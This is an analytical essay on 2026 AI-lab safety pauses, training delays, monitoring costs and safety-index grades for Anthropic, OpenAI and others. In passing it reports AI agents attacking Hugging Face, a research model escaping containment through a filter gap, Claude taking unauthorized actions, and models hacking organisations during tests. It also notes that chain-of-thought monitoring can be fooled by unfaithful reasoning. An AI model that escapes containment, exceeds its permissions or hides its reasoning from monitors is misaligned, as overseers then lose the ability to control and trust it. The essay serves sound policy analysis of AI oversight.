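After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could restart. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. It is unclear whether this run was for the more powerful model that OpenAI began training ten days later.

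The written policy may have played a part here. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, at which its framework required safeguards during development. But the evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI would have paused because of the policy alone. In the same announcement, the company said it would revise the framework.

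Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, welcomed the pause. She argued that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported her comments but found no assurance that either company would take enough time, partly because of market pressure.

OpenAI's next pause came a month later. In August it had set a rule for dangerous behaviour during training. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff should pause the work if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the alert came within 15 minutes and a person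 acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and a person ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI decided to start a new run rather than resume training that model, so the incident may have delayed its work by a good deal more than 11 days.

Anthropic's summer pause was less visible. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Less than two weeks later, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had stopped some of its training for several weeks after the incidents it disclosed in July. Some of that training was probably on hold when Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. Its statement was about whether its models'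 growing abilities required a pause, so the company didn't quite contradict itself, but an outsider would have got the wrong impression.

The pause did not stop Anthropic from releasing products either. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong post about the disclosure, mentions that the company had just released Fable 5.1.

The three pauses that followed an incident are weak evidence about the effect of founding promises, since almost any company would have stopped to investigate. OpenAI announced its pause first and gave the blunter of the two descriptions of the downside.

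### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining is harder to explain that way. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei says the company wanted better protection for the next model's weights and better alignment, and was not reacting to an incident. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay if he is "not satisfied" with progress by January. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause nine months before it chose to do something similar.

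Anthropic made two separate decisions, although some news reports treated this as a delayed release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The release pause could become the more expensive decision, since withholding a finished model usually costs a lab more than postponing a training run.

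Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. OpenAI's two pauses after incidents add up to 25 days, though they stopped different work. Anthropic may therefore have chosen to lose more time over the autumn than OpenAI was forced to lose.

It is still unclear how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would now spend its computing on the later stages of training anyway. This is the same problem as Larch's missing chips, and nothing Anthropic has published rules it out. Another reader replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That argument is reasonable because employees have spoken up before, but an employee would have to know the original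 schedule.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). They may have risen for reasons other than the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company had not confirmed. The higher share price doesn't show that a delay has no downside, but it does weaken the argument that shareholders would never accept one.

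### The cost in staff and computing

Moving people and chips to safety work slows research for as long as the move lasts. In April Anthropic gave its security team priority over other work, including research. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of model training, and stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its usual work, and most had met them by early summer.

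The autumn moves were aimed more directly at research. Nolan reports that Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Together they are perhaps 3% of Anthropic's roughly 5,600 employees, but a much larger share of the people who build frontier models. If they stay in their new jobs, the moves could slow Anthropic for longer than the pretraining delay. The moves also add to the safety work that the delay was meant to allow.

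OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If a lab's chips spend 60 days generating a model's attempts at training tasks, the same chips would need 72 days with monitoring. The extra 12 days are almost as long as the August pause, and they recur with every run. The true delay is probably shorter, since the overhead varies and training also includes steps that don't need monitoring. A lab can also avoid the delay by buying more chips.

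Even so, the monitoring is imperfect. It relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that research has shown this reasoning does not always accurately reflect what the model is doing. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to lie in their written reasoning.

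### Why six weeks might amount to three days

The best model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into a single scale, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points (14 × 6/52). METR's researchers estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic's score on the index also rose at twice the usual rate, six weeks of progress would be about 3.2 points.

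Both figures assume that all progress stops during the delay, which it doesn't. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how much postponing one pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities if research continued. Its median estimate is only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

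The number is so small because most of what a lab needs for its next advance doesn't depend on starting that run on time. Researchers can keep looking for better training methods with help from existing AI models, and they can use the waiting chips for other experiments. When pretraining starts in January, it will benefit from whatever they have learned since November. The lab mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers if it had been ready six weeks sooner.

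Suppose research goes 6% faster with the new model than with the best available alternative. In 42 days with the new model, researchers would make as much progress as in 44.5 days without it, so a lab that waits six weeks for the model loses about two and a half days of research. The real forecast is much more complicated, but this is roughly why a six-week delay can set research back by only a few days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the lab would lose six weeks of progress at the old pace.

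A shorter wait can therefore have a larger effect if it applies to the right activity. As an experiment, Anthropic has barred itself from using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones during the new model's first 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the same forecasting model to superintelligence, so its results are not an independent check on Lifland's.

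| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 5 months | No estimate given |

Lifland gives a single median of about two months for the whole 60-to-90-day range in the first column, and all these estimates are very uncertain. The waits have larger effects than the pretraining delay because they apply to every new model. The lab's researchers are always working with somewhat outdated AI, and each late model delays the next. By these estimates, the 14-day rule could slow dangerous capabilities several times as much as the six-week delay, even though *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails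 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the rule as a small first step and Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial.

The rule would have this effect only if Anthropic kept it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. Lifland's estimates for the longer waits also assume, generously, that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has promised its version only for models that advance the frontier. A rival with no such rule could also keep going and overtake Anthropic.

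Critics think that even the longer waits are much too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Gould and Bostock compare the proposal with Amodei's own statement in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Waits of 60 days would add about a third of a year. If the total delay grows in proportion to the length of each wait, each one would have to last about six months to add a full year.

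How much a delay matters depends on what a lab needs the time for. Anthropic repaired a large part of its training system in a month, and six weeks may well be enough to make a model's weights harder to steal. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's whole position depends on this kind of careful management and moderate caution being enough to make AI safe. Lifland expects that learning to align superintelligence with high confidence will take many years, so he would rather limit the computing that companies use for AI research, which Anthropic continued during its delay.

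## How safety-first labs compare with the others

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about their pauses for outsiders to compare them. Other groups have rated both companies, along with Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers, on how they test models, how they govern themselves and how much they disclose.

### Grades for nine companies

The widest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the pause letter that Bengio signed in 2023. In its short summary, *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute says it publishes the index's grades to create "reputational pressure".

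The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six results. It uses American school grades, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth none.

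Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 points). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and Meta got a D+ (1.32). The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D−. xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

In the previous edition, in December 2025, OpenAI had a C+ and Meta had a D. xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta moved from sixth place to fourth, while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. But the letter grades make some of these differences look larger than they are. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3 points, by 0.02 points, and Anthropic missed a B−, which starts at 2.7, by 0.04.

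The three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all got a C+ for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside testing before release. Anthropic leads largely because it scored higher on information sharing and on governance, where it got a B, compared with a C for OpenAI and a C− for Google DeepMind. One governance indicator is whether a company's legal structure commits it to put safety ahead of profit. This is close to measuring whether the company made a safety promise, so a good governance grade is weak evidence that the promise changed anything else.

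Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a B− the following summer, even though the company had in the meantime dropped its commitment to pause. The reviewers told Anthropic to reverse that change, but they seem to have given more weight to the detail in the rest of the policy. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own pledges to pause. No company got more than a D+ on preparing for AI that could threaten human survival.

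The index has one large weakness, which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. Companies control most of the evidence, so the reviewers often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. The five companies that answered the survey also got the five highest scores. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and its grade fell. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, or answering may give the reviewers more to reward. The institute also can't check what companies tell it, and it accepts that it may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture. The evidence was collected before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

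### Openness and safety reports

One of the six areas, information sharing, is effectively a transparency rating. It covers whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, explains how the models should behave, reports serious incidents and supports safety laws. Anthropic got a B+, down from an A− in December. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B−, Meta a D+, xAI a D and DeepSeek a D−.

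Companies rank in a different order on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score them mainly on what they disclose about their training data, their computing and how people use their models. In December 2025, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and xAI scored 14, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the middle. IBM made no founding promise about safety, but it sells to large businesses that want to know what they are buying. The researchers suggested that the biggest AI companies disclose enough to avoid an embarrassingly low score and have little reason to disclose more.

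The most practical test of openness is whether a lab publishes a safety report when it launches a model, since a report published weeks later comes too late for people deciding whether to use the model at launch. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a report with each new frontier model since January 2026. American labs could still largely choose whether to do this in 2025, so that year's record is better evidence of what they do voluntarily.

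Anthropic published a long safety report with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI launched its research agent, deep research, about three weeks before publishing its safety report, and released GPT-4.1 without one, saying that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model became available. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its report six weeks later. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called that launch "reckless". Meta's safety information for Llama 4 was brief, and DeepSeek released its R1 model in January without a safety report.

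Two of the three labs with some history of promising safety published their safety reports late, or not at all, for at least one important model. Anthropic did better, but publishing a report is easier than delaying a launch. A company that has finished its tests can write them up in time for the launch, and if it hasn't finished them, the incomplete testing is a bigger problem than the missing report.

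Risk reports differ in quality as well as timeliness. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* compared several companies' reports on the risk of losing control of their models. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, thought Meta's report on Muse Spark was "notably better" than xAI's on Grok 4.1 or OpenAI's on GPT-5.5 because Meta used its evidence to reach an overall judgement of the risk, though OpenAI's report did contain a fair amount of relevant evidence. Only Anthropic's report on Mythos discussed how bad behaviour might spread among copies of a model already in use, but Redwood found that part ad hoc and poorly connected to the report's conclusions. This comparison covers one kind of risk and a handful of reports, but it shows that a company with no founding promise can produce a better risk report than OpenAI.

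### Counting safety research

Counts of published research don't compare labs on a like-for-like basis. In 2024 the think tank IAPS counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022. It left out Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute also tracks each company's safety papers, extending a list from the website AI Lab Watch, and its reviewers consider them in one of the six grades. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

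A raw count of safety papers favours big labs. If one lab has 1,000 researchers and publishes 40 safety papers a year, while another has 100 researchers and publishes 20, the second publishes half as many papers but five times as many per researcher. Labs also keep some safety work private, and a single good method can matter more than a dozen papers. Readers can probably use a count to distinguish a lab that does a lot of safety research from one that does almost none, but not to rank the leaders.

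### What METR found inside Anthropic

A reviewer with access to a company's private documents can check some of what the institute's experts must take on trust. In early 2026 METR ran a trial assessment of the risk that companies' own AI agents might escape their control. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants. xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the four participants, so the trial shows which companies were willing to let outsiders review them but not which is safest.

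METR has since published more detailed reviews of Anthropic. The company's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misalignment in its models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic reasons that its models probably can't do much harm without being noticed, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop most of the harm from lesser problems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of the risk of such a catastrophe from "very low" to "low" after its models hacked other organisations during tests.

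In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic, on balance, that the risk was low in July. They agreed mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the private version of the report also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

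Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as fairly lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. It had also disclosed a good deal that made it look bad. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers several of these admissions, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic had the best grade in the index but couldn't convince METR, a careful outside reviewer, that its models were aligned. That doesn't show Anthropic is less safe than its rivals, because companies that publish less give reviewers less to criticise.

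METR's second assessment bears on how long that "low" rating will last. For eleven weeks up to 29 October, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

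The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The tests also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, which real research often lacks. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers go faster, is a reasonable safety argument, but withholding them also protects the company's lead.

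METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Anthropic had said in August that a doubling would be a warning sign, and that one hadn't happened yet. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

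The two assessments are more worrying together than either is alone. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because they can't yet do enough damage, faster progress shortens the time until they can. A capability gap that would have taken a year to close at the old pace would take about six months at the new one, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to the pace rising further over the next year. No comparable outside figure exists for OpenAI or Google, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic is unusual in this.

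### The safest grade and the strongest model

Anthropic was also at the top of the capability rankings in November 2026. The independent tester Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 65 on its index, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Meta's Muse Wonder had scored 44. Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index, and Astra roughly matched it about a week later. A small lead on either index is weak evidence of which model will do a particular job better, and neither index can include models that labs keep internal.

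Anthropic hoped to lead on both capability and safety, as part of its race to the top. But the safety index grades a company's practices, not the danger its models create. Suppose one lab's model could cause 10 units of harm, and its safeguards prevent 70% of that. Another lab's weaker model could cause 2 units, and its safeguards prevent only 10%. The first lab deserves a much better grade, but its model could still cause 3 units of harm, compared with 1.8 for the second. A careful lab with the strongest model could therefore be more dangerous than a careless one that is a year behind, at least until the careless one catches up.

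### Does the founding promise explain the differences?

The table puts the main results together. DeepSeek stands for the Chinese developers.

| Company | Founding promise on safety | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade and score, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 | Safety reports at launch, 2025 | Took part in METR's 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B+ | On time for Claude Opus 4 | Yes |
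| OpenAI | Yes, mainly about money | C+ | C (2.28) | B− | Late for deep research, none for GPT-4.1 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Only loosely | C | C (2.01) | B− | Late for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes |
| Meta | No | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | Brief for Llama 4 | Yes |
| xAI | No | D | F (0.65) | D | Late for Grok 4 | No |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F (0.47) | D− | None with R1 | No |
| SSI | Yes | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | No model to report on | No |
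| LawZero | Yes | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | No model to report on | No |

The three companies with some kind of founding concern about safety took the top three places out of nine. If their founding promises had nothing to do with the grades, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 84, about 1.2%. If DeepMind doesn't count as one of them because its promise was so loose, the chance of OpenAI and Anthropic taking the top two places is 1 in 36, about 2.8%.

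But the same calculation supports any other trait those three companies share. They also make the strongest public models, so they have more dangerous abilities to test for and get more attention from governments and the press. Mistral has less reason to run elaborate tests for bioweapons if its models are well behind. If this explanation is right, another company that reached the frontier would soon start to act more like Anthropic, whatever its founders had promised.

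A company's size explains less of its score than one might expect. Google, Meta and Alibaba are all very large, but their scores range from 0.87 to 2.01, and Anthropic, which is smaller than any of them, scored highest. Money surely helps a company run more tests and write longer reports, but having money doesn't guarantee that it will.

The type of customer could matter more. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which may ask how a supplier tests its models before signing a contract. IBM's transparency score also fits this explanation. But Mistral also sells to businesses, and it came last in the safety index.

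Regulation also seems to explain only part of the difference. The institute's reviewers noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. They also attributed most of Z.ai's rating to Chinese regulation. But xAI failed even with its new framework, and Mistral is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules. Laws can probably make a company publish a safety framework more easily than they can make it do safety work well.

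Public image is the hardest of these to separate from the promise. Anthropic attracts staff and customers partly because of its reputation for safety, so a bad grade would hurt it more than it would hurt xAI. It could therefore behave well to protect its image even if its managers had stopped believing in the mission. But the founding promise created that image, so it would still be affecting what Anthropic does, even if the company kept it only to avoid embarrassment.

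Two pairs of similar companies give a little support to the view that founding promises matter, though the companies in each pair also differ in many other ways. Google and Meta are both advertising giants that sell to the public under the same laws, but Google scores 0.69 points higher, perhaps because it bought a lab whose founders cared about safety. OpenAI and xAI both make popular chatbots, and Elon Musk helped found both, but OpenAI scores 1.63 points higher. Musk's role in both also suggests that having one founder who worries about safety isn't enough to make a company score well.

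However, a founding promise can't explain why some labs' grades have improved, because the promise stays the same from one edition of the index to the next. Meta failed in the first edition in 2024, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, and now has a D+. Stocktwits reported that Google DeepMind had a C− in a mid-2025 edition, and it now has a C. New laws, new managers or the grades themselves might explain these improvements.

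Nine companies are too few to determine statistically how much each of at least five possible explanations contributes. The evidence supports the conclusion that labs with a founding promise currently have better safety practices on average, and that Anthropic is the best of them on most measures. But the promise doesn't guarantee good practice, since OpenAI skipped a safety report and all three labs weakened their pledges to pause. The evidence also can't show that a new lab would behave better because its founders made such a promise.

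The index leaves out SSI and LawZero because it mainly covers companies that have released highly capable models. SSI would almost certainly get an F if it were graded on what it has published, but mostly because it has published so little. Of the safety-first labs, the ratings therefore cover only those that decided to sell products. They omit the labs that refused, whose promises did most to change what they build.
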